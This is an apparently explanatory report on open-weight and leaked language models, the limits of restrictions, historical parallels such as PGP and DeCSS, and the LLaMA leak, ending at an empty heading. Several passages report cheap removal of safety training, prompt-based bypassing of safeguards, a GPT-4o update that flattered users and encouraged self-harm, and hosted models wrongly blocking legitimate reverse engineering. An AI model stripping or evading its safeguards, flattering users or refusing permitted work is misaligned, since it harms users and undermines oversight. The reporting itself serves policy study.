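# Open-weight and leaked language models: how they spread to home hardware and across borders, and what restrictions can stop

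## What model weights are and where a restriction can act

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and nearly everything it can do depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Companies such as OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek set these numbers through training, a long and expensive computation over huge amounts of text. Some companies keep the weights on their own machines and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model at home or on rented computers in another country. Governments and companies have tried to limit this spread with licences, takedowns, bans and export rules. How much these measures can achieve depends on what the weights are and on where a restriction applies between developer and user.

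### Weights, tokens and inference

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of France is", a decent model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". The model does this computation with a neural network, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The term "parameters" also covers some other learned numbers, but in practice people use the two terms interchangeably, since a model with 70 billion parameters has about 70 billion weights.

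During training, software runs the network on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Whatever the model learns about French grammar or organic chemistry is stored in the weights. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts.

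Inference means running the finished model. A program splits the user's text into tokens, converts them to numbers and passes these through the layers, multiplying by the weights. The result is a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. An ordinary weights file has no mechanism for checking who is using it, and the program can run the model without contacting its developer.

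To run a model without its maker, a person needs the weights, the tokenizer (the tool that cuts text into tokens), a description of the network's architecture and enough code to put them together. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four items to define an open-weight model. The weights are by far the largest of the four. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes. That is too much for the memory of most home computers unless someone compresses the model first, but it fits on a portable drive, and copying it costs almost nothing even if the model was very expensive to make.

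### Degrees of access

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access to a model, from least to most open. At the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, people can use it through a website or app. The third offers an API, an interface through which other programs send requests, and the fourth also lets users fine-tune the model, or train it further to change how it behaves. At the fifth, users can download the weights. The sixth and seventh add the training data and code, with restrictions on use at the sixth and none at the seventh.

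For anyone who wants to restrict a model, the important distinction is whether users can download its weights. Users can reach a hosted model only through a service running on someone else's computers. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download, under any licence. Many people call such models "open source", but most of their developers withhold the training data and code, and some attach conditions that open-source software would not have. A leaked model is one whose weights circulate without the developer's permission. Leaked models have no row of their own among the seven levels, but their holders can technically do the same things with them as with published ones.

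| Degree of access | What the user holds | Example | What stands in the user's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | An account; the weights stay on the host's machines | Claude 4, GPT-5 | The host, which can refuse any request |
| Published with a restrictive licence | The weights | Llama 4 | Licence terms and general law |
| Published freely | The weights, sometimes also data and code | DeepSeek R1 | General law |
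| Leaked | The weights | Meta's first LLaMA model, 2023 | General law, including the developer's claims against whoever copies it |

For every degree except the hosted one, the last column lists only legal obstacles. A licence may forbid a use, but the software will still run. Licences work best against companies that can be located and have something to lose, and poorly against anonymous users. Companies also offer open-weight models as hosted services with their own rules, but a customer who dislikes one service's rules can often switch to another or download the weights.

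### What the developer gives up

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the host of a model can do: monitor use, limit how much anyone uses it, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and shut the model down. The list supports their argument for keeping the most capable models off the open internet, but advocates of open weights hardly dispute the list itself. These abilities can be grouped into four powers, to monitor, refuse, update and withdraw, and the developer has none of them over a copy on somebody else's machine.

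A developer can monitor conversations only if they pass through its computers. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and said it had banned and reported accounts engaged in misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explained that Anthropic could discover this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. When a model runs on the user's own hardware, the prompts and answers can stay there. The developer can still study modified versions that people post publicly, but it cannot see private use.

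A developer can restrict a model through the service that hosts it or through the model's training. The service can filter inputs and outputs, check customers' identities, and use geoblocks to turn away users from certain countries or under certain ownership. These controls are separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can leave them out. The developer can also train the model to decline harmful requests. The effects of this training are stored in the weights and remain when the model is downloaded, but further training can undo them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards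 already exist, so users don't each have to repeat this work.

Users also bypass the protections on hosted models with clever prompts, and researchers have removed one such model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service. But with a hosted model, the developer has a chance to notice and close the account.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to compare how hosted and open-weight models can be updated or withdrawn. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to switch, but everyone who preferred the old file or never heard the news would have kept it.

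Releasing a model's weights reduces the developer's control but often benefits users. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart, drawn from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues. Two are the inability to monitor use and the inability to rescind access. The other three are broader access, easier customisation and the ability to adapt and run the model locally, and these are much of the reason people want such models. A downloaded copy also stays the same, while a developer can change or retire a hosted model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had a March and a June version in 2023, and Michaelov and colleagues note that scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by as much as 60% between versions. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the work on them. Hosted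 models can also block legitimate work. CBS News reports that when the model-sharing company Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, hosted models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, and the company turned to open-weight models instead.

### Where a restriction can act

A restriction can act on the developer before release, the transfer of the files, the hosting platform, the hardware, or the user and any service built on the model. Joe Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that government controls can still work after the weights are out, but only at the right chokepoints.

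Before release, the developer holds every copy, barring theft, and can still change the model or decide not to publish it. The Chinese company Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access through an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote. A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody can restore an ability the model never acquired. Bengio and colleagues rate this as ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training. The protection is still partial, because users can supply the missing information in a prompt, and Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning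 may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Rules on transfer treat model weights as goods that cross a border. An export control requires a government licence to send a technology abroad or give foreigners access to it. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence for the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced that it would not enforce the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A licence requirement restrains only exporters who obey the law, so the weights also need good security. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

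Most people get published weights from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face or China's ModelScope. The platform can delete a model that someone has modified to cause harm, or ask users to identify themselves before they download a model. But Casper and colleagues say that platforms struggle to find harmful modified models reliably among so many uploads, and modified versions often lack the conditions placed on the original model.

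Hardware is harder to copy than a file. The BIS rule of November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries. The threshold is far above the computing power in any private house, so the rule affects large operations but not home users.

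Lawmakers can also regulate what people do with the file without trying to remove it. Under the EU AI Act's Code of Practice, as Tse and colleagues describe it, a company that significantly changes a general-purpose model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk becomes its "provider" and takes on a provider's duties. This is easier to enforce against businesses with customers in Europe than against a hobbyist. It is still unsettled who should be responsible for harm when someone modifies a model for a bad purpose.

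### What a restriction may be for

Supporters and critics of a restriction often misunderstand each other because they have different aims in mind. A restriction may be meant to prevent all copies, reduce ordinary use, or delay capable use, and it can achieve one of these aims without achieving another.

Preventing all copies is the most demanding aim, because a single surviving copy can be used to make any number of others. Bengio and colleagues see no way to recall every copy of a model once its weights are available for download, so in practice the aim makes sense only while the weights are still secret. A restriction achieves it if the weights stay secret.

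A restriction can reduce ordinary use just by making the model inconvenient. Tse and colleagues describe ordinary users as people who rely on ready-made tools and do not modify weights themselves. If a model disappears from the main platforms, many of them will give up. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to casual malicious users but concede that motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. Measuring the effect requires comparing how many people used the model before and after the restriction, and how many moved to a mirror site or a similar model. The barrier is fragile because one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download.

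Capable use means use of a strong model by people with the skill and equipment to do a great deal with it. Restrictions on capable use can be judged by how long they delay it. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, as Tse and colleagues observe, so limits on chips may slow such users even when the weights are public. Withholding a closed model's weights can also delay them, but only until an open-weight model catches up. This interval, the capability lag, was less than a year on prominent benchmarks in early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. If they are right, keeping one company's weights secret delays comparable open-weight capability by months, unless other developers withhold theirs too. Whether that delay justifies the secrecy depends on what defenders do with the time, for instance whether they repair vulnerable software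 before attackers have equally good tools.

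## Earlier restricted files: encryption, DVD copying, file sharing and printable guns, 1991–2021

Governments and film studios tried to control the spread of digital files long before anyone published model weights. The US government restricted the export of encryption software and later ordered a company to take down designs for printable guns. Film studios went to court over a DVD-copying program and over file-sharing sites. None of these efforts removed every copy, but some changed what ordinary people did. The differences between the cases help explain when a restriction works.

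### Encryption: PGP and the US export rules

In June 1991 somebody posted Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, had written the program so that ordinary people could encrypt their messages, scrambling them so that only the intended recipient could read them. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a felony (Weise, *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program*, Associated Press, 1996). Officials worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their communications from American intelligence agencies. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years. He maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet himself (*Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, IEEE Cipher, 1996).

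The export rules covered software on disks and networks but left a gap for printed text. In 1995 Zimmermann arranged for MIT Press to publish PGP's source code, the program's human-readable text, as a book, and then applied for a licence to export the book. *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy*, an essay from the consulting firm BRG, explains why this was awkward for the government. If officials allowed the export, they could hardly prosecute someone for sending the same text over a network. If they refused, the courts would almost certainly overrule them, and the ruling might also overturn the other controls on encryption.

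Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, described rebuilding PGP 2.6.1 at the University of Bremen in Germany by scanning the book's pages and converting the images to text with software. The foreword warned that the book might not be exportable, but he noted that international distributors didn't seem to care.

In January 1996 the prosecutors decided not to prosecute Zimmermann, whose lawyer, Dubois (1996), published the letter he received from them in *News Release*. The prosecutor, William Keane, warned people not to conclude that the internet was "now free for export", a remark McCullagh (1996) forwarded to a mailing list in *Re*. Critics in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted* thought the law was unenforceable because the technology already circulated worldwide.

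Volunteers repeated the scanning on a larger scale for PGP 5.0 in 1997. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that activists took 12 printed volumes with 6,000 pages of code to Norway. Antonomasia (1997), in *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, wrote that about 80 people proofread the scanned text before the program would compile. Volunteers then posted the code on a University of Oslo website. But IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* mentions that the same code had already appeared on a Dutch site, where nobody claimed that it had left the United States legally. The scanning gave foreigners a copy they could call lawful after an unlawful one was already available, so the rule mostly burdened the people who tried to obey it.

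Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, which he wanted to publish as a paper, as source code and as instructions in English. The State Department told him that he needed a licence for all three, and conceded that the paper was exempt only after he sued. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held by two to one that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no time limit applied once they referred an application to the President, and no court could review the final decision. The majority reasoned that programmers write and read source code to exchange ideas, so requiring a licence to publish it restricted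 speech. That argument would be harder to make for a file of 70 billion weights, which nobody can read.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew the decision and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, so the decision never became a lasting precedent. The government loosened its oversight of open-source encryption before the rehearing could take place, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge. The new rules also let companies export most mass-market products with strong encryption after a technical review. American software companies had lobbied for this for years because they were losing foreign customers to competitors without such limits.

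By then the rules had shaped the software that most people used. To sell abroad, Netscape and Microsoft made "export" versions of their web browsers, which encrypted traffic with 40-bit keys instead of 128-bit ones. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has only about a trillion possibilities, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Many Americans also ended up with the export version because it was easier to download. They could have obtained stronger encryption with some effort, but most people keep whatever their browser comes with.

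The weakened versions also left flaws that outlasted the rules by 15 years. Web servers had to support export-grade encryption to communicate with export browsers, and many still supported it long after people had stopped using those browsers. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack in which someone who could intercept a connection altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit RSA key, the largest the old rules had allowed, and a bug made several popular browsers accept the key even though they had not requested it. By 2015 anyone could break such a key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing, and then read or change the traffic.

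Two months later researchers disclosed Logjam, an attack that used a similar trick against Diffie–Hellman, another way for a browser and server to agree on a secret key. Many servers shared the same few prime numbers, so an attacker could do about a week of computing on one prime and then break each connection that used it in about a minute. About 8% of the secure sites among the web's million most popular were vulnerable. American sites and users were exposed too.

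By the time the investigation started, the export rules had failed to keep PGP inside the United States. They were much better at limiting the encryption that ordinary people had by default, and that probably mattered more to an intelligence agency for most of the 1990s.

### DVD copying: DeCSS

Film studios encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System, or CSS, so that only licensed players could show them. In October 1999 a program called DeCSS appeared on the internet. It removed the encryption and let users copy a film to a hard disk. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, had written it with people he knew only online. He said they wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player at the time.

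Eight studios sued Eric Corley under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans distributing tools that defeat copy protection. Corley had posted DeCSS on the website of his magazine, *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*. In January 2000 a federal judge ordered him to take the program down. He complied but kept linking to other sites that had it. Supporters posted more copies in protest, and by July 2000 his list of links had grown to nearly 500. Some people published the method in forms that made the ban look silly, including a long poem in haiku, a T-shirt and a huge prime number whose digits encoded the program. In 2001 two programmers at MIT wrote a decryption program in under 500 bytes of code, short enough for an email signature.

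Corley lost again on appeal. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that prohibited him from posting DeCSS or linking to it. Hilden (2001) criticised this result in *The Dubious Logic of Prohibiting Journalists from Posting or Even Linking*. The judges agreed that computer code can be speech, but they reasoned that the law targeted what DeCSS did when run, and that the government has more room to regulate what a program does than the ideas its code expresses. The type of restriction probably explains much of the difference from Bernstein's case. Bernstein had to ask permission to publish from an official who could refuse for almost any reason, whereas the copyright law banned a defined type of tool for everyone.

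The order bound Corley and his magazine, so the other copies stayed online, and programs that decrypt DVDs are still easy to find. The law was more effective against companies. 321 Studios, which had sold DVD-copying software in shops, closed in 2004 after film studios won court orders against it. Someone who wanted to copy a DVD now had to know what to search for and trust software from a stranger. It is hard to say how much copying this prevented, because internet video was changing people's habits at the same time.

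The law also affected people who weren't copying films. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes two cases that critics cited to argue that the law discouraged free speech. Edward Felten, a professor who had decrypted software that protected digital music, faced a threat of liability if he presented his findings. Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, faced criminal charges.

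### File sharing: blocking one site and blocking many

Researchers have better evidence on film piracy, because market-research companies pay volunteers for permission to record which websites they visit. People who pirate films use several kinds of site. With BitTorrent, users download pieces of a file from one another, and a site such as The Pirate Bay only helps them find each other. Meta's leaked LLaMA weights also spread through BitTorrent in 2023. A cyberlocker stores whole files on its own servers. A linking site collects links to films on cyberlockers but stores none itself.

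Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied three rounds of court-ordered website blocks in the United Kingdom. Six internet providers, with about 98% of the market between them, had to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The pirated films stayed online, and users could get round the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country.

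For the 2014 round, the researchers had monthly data on 24,620 people over seven months. For the earlier rounds, the tracking company would release only averages for ten groups of users. The blocks applied to almost everyone at once, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. They instead compared people who had visited the blocked sites often with people who had visited them rarely or never, because any change caused by the blocks should be largest among the heaviest users.

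Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me if You Can*, studied a different measure, the German police's seizure of the linking site kino.to on 8 June 2011. They followed 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and the UK through 2011 and compared Germany with the other three countries.

| Measure | Visits to the targeted sites | Other piracy | Lawful viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2012: one site blocked | Down 80–95% | More visits to other torrent sites | No lasting increase |
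| UK, 2013: 19 sites blocked | Down 80–90% | Fewer visits to cyberlockers; no fall at other torrent sites | Visits to paid streaming sites up 8% among affected users |
| UK, 2014: 53 sites blocked | Down 88% | Fewer visits to unblocked piracy sites | Visits to paid streaming sites up 7–12% among affected users |
| Germany, 2011: kino.to closed | Site offline | Total piracy down 4.5% | No clear increase nationally |

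When the courts blocked only The Pirate Bay, its users went to other torrent sites or used VPNs. After the two larger rounds of blocking, some users started paying for streaming. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the 2014 blocks brought paid streaming services 44,000 to 60,000 additional subscribers a month in Great Britain, equal to 2.3–3.1% of the subscribers Netflix gained in the UK that year. The gain for the film industry was modest, but it shows that a block can change behaviour even when every film remains online.

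Danaher and colleagues considered two explanations, that blocking many sites had frightened users or that it had made films harder to find. Fear should have reduced visits to all unblocked piracy sites, but in 2013 visits fell for cyberlockers and not for torrent sites. The blocked sites included linking sites that had led people to the cyberlockers, so the pattern fits the second explanation better. Users who lose one familiar site probably know another. If they lose 20, they have to find a new one, learn how it works and risk downloading malware.

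The study covered only three months after each round, so users may have found new sites later. For 2013 the researchers had only ten groups to compare, and under their most cautious test the increase in paid streaming was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08). *Website Blocking Revisited*, an earlier paper by the same team published by the Technology Policy Institute, estimated the increase for that round at 12%, so the exact size is uncertain. The university programme behind the research receives unrestricted funding from the Motion Picture Association of America, though the researchers report that nobody outside the team had any control over the work.

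The kino.to raid removed a site with a 79% share of German visits to unlicensed streaming sites, yet its former users reduced their piracy by only about 27%, and most of that drop came in the first five weeks. The site had offered at least 1.3 million links, about 99% of which led to films on other companies' servers rather than its own. The second-largest site, movie2k.to, grew from about 10% of the market to 55% within four weeks. A new site, kinoX.to, then opened, and after another month each of the two had about a third of the market. The remaining third was spread over 17 smaller sites, so police no longer had one obvious target. Danaher and colleagues list the kino.to case among those with no fall in total piracy, but Aguiar and colleagues measured a small one.

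Publicity about the raid seems to have attracted new users. Germans who had never visited kino.to but read an article about its closure increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35%, mainly because some articles named alternative sites or suggested that viewers had nothing to fear from the law. This group included only 100 people, so the figure could be far off, but it suggests that a very public ban could draw people to what it prohibits.

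Germans did not turn to paid services as some Britons later did. The courts blocked far more sites in Britain, but British users also had more lawful services to choose from. Netflix opened there in January 2012 and did not reach Germany until 2014. In 2011 Germans still got almost all their lawful home video on disc. The two studies can't separate the effect of the number of sites from that of the quality of lawful services, and Aguiar and colleagues suspect that better and cheaper services would have led more people to switch.

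Other studies reviewed by Danaher and colleagues suggest that it matters whether enforcement removes the films themselves. When US authorities closed the cyberlocker Megaupload in 2012, vast numbers of stored files disappeared with it, and digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5–8.5%. E-book sales rose by 15% after a private company got pirated copies removed from websites and search results. Threats against individual users worked for a time in Sweden, where music sales rose by 36% for six months and then returned to normal as enforcement weakened.

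Later studies of site blocks in Brazil and India between 2019 and 2021 found increases in lawful viewing similar to those in Britain, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, although blocking 174 sites in Brazil also sent some users to unblocked ones. In *Website Blocking Revisited*, Smith, Danaher and Telang suggest that each new round of blocking may achieve less, because the remaining pirates are more scattered or less willing to pay. They still see a reason to continue, since piracy might otherwise return to its old level.

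### Printable guns: Defense Distributed

Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, began posting design files for guns and gun parts in December 2012, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *Analysis of Settlement Agreement Reached in 3D Gun Printing Case*. In May 2013 it released plans for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Users downloaded the plans over 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then ordered the company to take them down, arguing that posting the files online exported technical data about weapons without a licence. It relied on the same arms regulations that it had applied to PGP and to Bernstein's code. The company complied, but users had already put copies on The Pirate Bay.

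Defense Distributed sued in 2015 on free-speech grounds. The government persuaded a trial court and an appeals court to leave the order in force while the case continued. In April 2018 its lawyers were still arguing that printable weapons posed unique threats to world peace and national security, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). They agreed to settle before the month ended. Josh Blackman, one of the company's lawyers, lists the signed agreement under 28 June in *Defense Distributed Litigation*. The agreement required the State Department to send a letter approving the files for "unlimited distribution" (quoted in Snopes, 2018). A State Department spokeswoman explained that the Justice Department had expected to lose the case on First Amendment grounds.

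The department sent its letter on 27 July 2018. Four days later, according to Law360's *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, a federal judge in Washington State temporarily blocked the release in a lawsuit brought by several states. In November 2019 he set aside the department's decision. The Washington State Attorney General's Office said he found that the department had ignored matters Congress considered important and had given no substantial evidence for abandoning its own earlier findings about the danger. The ruling concerned how an agency must justify reversing its position, and it left open whether Americans have a right to publish such files.

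The government tried again with a formal rule that moved the files from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. Another judge of the same court suspended that part of the rule in March 2020. First Amendment Watch's *The 3D Guns Controversy* explains that the central question in the appeal was whether courts may review decisions to take items off the list. The Ninth Circuit decided that they may not, lifted the suspension in April 2021 and told the judge to dismiss the case. Gun-rights groups celebrated the decision in The Shooting Wire (2021). The Commerce Department's rule still required publishers to get a licence before posting files that a machine could use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver, its main regulated part.

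Eight years of orders and lawsuits did a lot to determine whether one company could lawfully post its files online, but they had very little effect on the copies on other sites. The order against online posting still let the company send the files to customers inside the United States, and in 2018 the company began selling them that way. Other designers didn't wait for the courts, and in 2020 one in Germany released files for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that builders could make without the gun parts that European law regulates.

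The number of people who made a working gun from these files is much harder to estimate than the number who downloaded them. A builder needed a suitable printer, ammunition, time and some skill, and an American who wanted a gun could usually buy a better one in a shop. These factors may have limited ordinary use more than the State Department's order did.

### Five factors that explain the results

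Four cases are too few to prove a general rule, and they differ in several ways, but five factors explain much of why the results varied: how large the file is, how much it costs to use, how many intermediaries must cooperate, how quickly it goes out of date, and whether a lawful substitute exists.

Small files are easy to keep in circulation. DeCSS fitted on a T-shirt and PGP in a set of books. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which would fill over 90 million pages at 3,000 characters a page, so printing it is not feasible. A large file also costs more to host, and fewer people will keep a spare copy. But 140 gigabytes is only about 16 or 17 full double-layer DVDs, and file sharers were exchanging films in large numbers well before 2012. File size discourages casual copying but doesn't stop people who have a fast connection and a large disk.

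The equipment needed to use a file also limits its spread. An ordinary computer could run PGP or play a pirated film. A gun file is just as easy to copy, but it is useless without a machine to make the parts. Language models fall between the two, because small ones run on ordinary computers and the largest need expensive hardware. The hardware obstacle shrinks as equipment gets cheaper or people find ways to run the same model on less of it.

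The UK blocks give the clearest evidence about intermediaries, because the country, the method and the providers stayed the same while the number of blocked sites changed. Six companies could cut most visits to any site on the list, but they could not make users give up piracy until the list covered enough of the alternatives. Encryption in browsers was easier to control, since two companies supplied most of the market and both wanted to export legally. A restriction on weights should therefore be most effective where a few law-abiding companies handle nearly all downloads, and least effective where users can pass the file among themselves. Removing one model page while leaving dozens of copies would resemble the Pirate Bay block of 2012, which left users with other sites to turn to.

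An escaped copy of a file is useful until it goes out of date. DeCSS kept working because the studios could not change the encryption on DVDs without making millions of existing players useless. For Blu-ray, the next type of disc, they chose a system that lets them revoke stolen keys. PGP needed new versions, so volunteers had to repeat Hortmann's 1995 scanning effort in 1997. A leaked model keeps working indefinitely but falls behind newer ones, so its holders may want another leak within a year or two. They won't need one if other developers publish better models in the meantime.

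Lawful substitutes can help a restriction or make it pointless, depending on its purpose. Film studios wanted viewers to pay, so they benefited whenever someone moved from a blocked site to Netflix. Linux users in 1999 had no licensed player, which gave them a reason to seek out DeCSS and made the ban look unfair. Substitutes defeated the purpose of restricting encryption, because equally strong foreign programs also hid messages from American agencies, as PGP did. The same distinction applies to a ban on a language model. A good alternative makes the ban easier to accept and enforce if the government mainly wants people to stop using a particular company's model, but if it wants to keep a dangerous ability out of people's hands, the ban does not help when they can get an equally capable model from someone else.

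## From staged release to the LLaMA leak, 2019–2024

In 2019, OpenAI withheld a language model, but outsiders built their own version. Developers then tried sharing their weights only with approved researchers, but in 2023 one of those models, Meta's LLaMA, leaked to the public within about a week. Meta found that it had little legal power to get the files back, and it let almost anyone download its next model for free.

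### GPT-2 and its replication

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs from a short prompt, on 14 February 2019. Researchers often published their weights alongside their papers, as Google had with its BERT model a few months earlier. OpenAI published a paper but released only a version with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. It also called the decision an experiment, since it expected later models to need more caution and wanted researchers to start discussing how to publish them.

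Many researchers objected that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and that nobody could check its claims or study defences without the model.

OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May and a 774-million-parameter version in August. Between releases it watched for misuse and worked with outside research groups. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 774-million-parameter version's 6.72. The model already public therefore carried most of the risk from believable fake text. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

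By then the public had a model of the same size. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, had published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter replica. They followed the description in OpenAI's paper, collected a similar set of web pages, and used about $50,000 of free cloud computing from Google. Their model did about as well as GPT-2 on several standard tests. They argued that if two people could do this, a malicious group could too, so withholding the weights mainly hindered people working on defences. A student, Connor Leahy, had announced a replica in June but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI and others.

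The staged release therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months, although OpenAI took nearly nine to complete it. In 2020, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an API and did not publish the weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, so two graduates with free cloud credits could no longer copy it.

### Access by application

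Researchers who wanted to study large models disliked depending on a company's API. In May 2022 Meta offered them OPT-175B, a model the same size as GPT-3. Anyone could download most of the smaller versions, but only researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the largest. Its licence allowed only non-commercial research.

OPT-175B took up 350 gigabytes and needed several expensive data-centre processors to run, so few people outside a well-equipped laboratory could have used a stolen copy. The application system seems to have kept OPT-175B from leaking in the ten months before LLaMA leaked, since Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called LLaMA the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak to the public.

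### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in versions with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. It planned to give the weights to researchers case by case, under a non-commercial licence meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". The terms were much like those for OPT-175B, but many more people had reason to want LLaMA. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on several tests. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, that version could run on a single data-centre processor that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour.

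On 3 March a user posted a torrent link for the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (Tech Newsday, 2023) dates the post a day earlier and names the user as "llamanon". The four models came to about 235 gigabytes, small enough for people used to sharing films to download. Matthew Di Ferrante, a researcher with access to Meta's official files, compared them with the leaked ones and found them identical.

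The torrent link soon appeared on Meta's own page on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone can propose a change to a public project there, and visitors can see the proposal before the project's owner accepts or rejects it. Somebody proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA instructions, supposedly to save the company bandwidth. A commenter on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* noticed that the link had been there for days and wondered whether the leak was a publicity stunt. Neglect is a simpler explanation, especially since Meta was asking other sites to remove the files.

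Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but said the company still believed its approach balanced responsibility and openness. Meta kept giving the weights to approved researchers and told Fortune that it would not end its open research practices (*Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, 2023).

Outside experts disagreed about how bad this was. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that Meta had ended up with the worst of both arrangements, because most of the public still had no official access while any malicious person who looked for the model could get it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that each widely distributed model gave people another chance to discover a dangerous ability that its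 makers had missed. Shawn Presser, an engineer who published download instructions, thought unrestricted release would do at least ten times as much good as harm. He offered no calculation, and both his estimate and Clark's worry were hard to test at the time.

In early March most people had no machine that could run the largest version, so Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, expected hardware to be the main obstacle. Within weeks volunteers had written llama.cpp, a program that ran the smaller versions on ordinary computers, and a Stanford team had fine-tuned one of them into a chatbot called Alpaca.

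### What the takedowns reached

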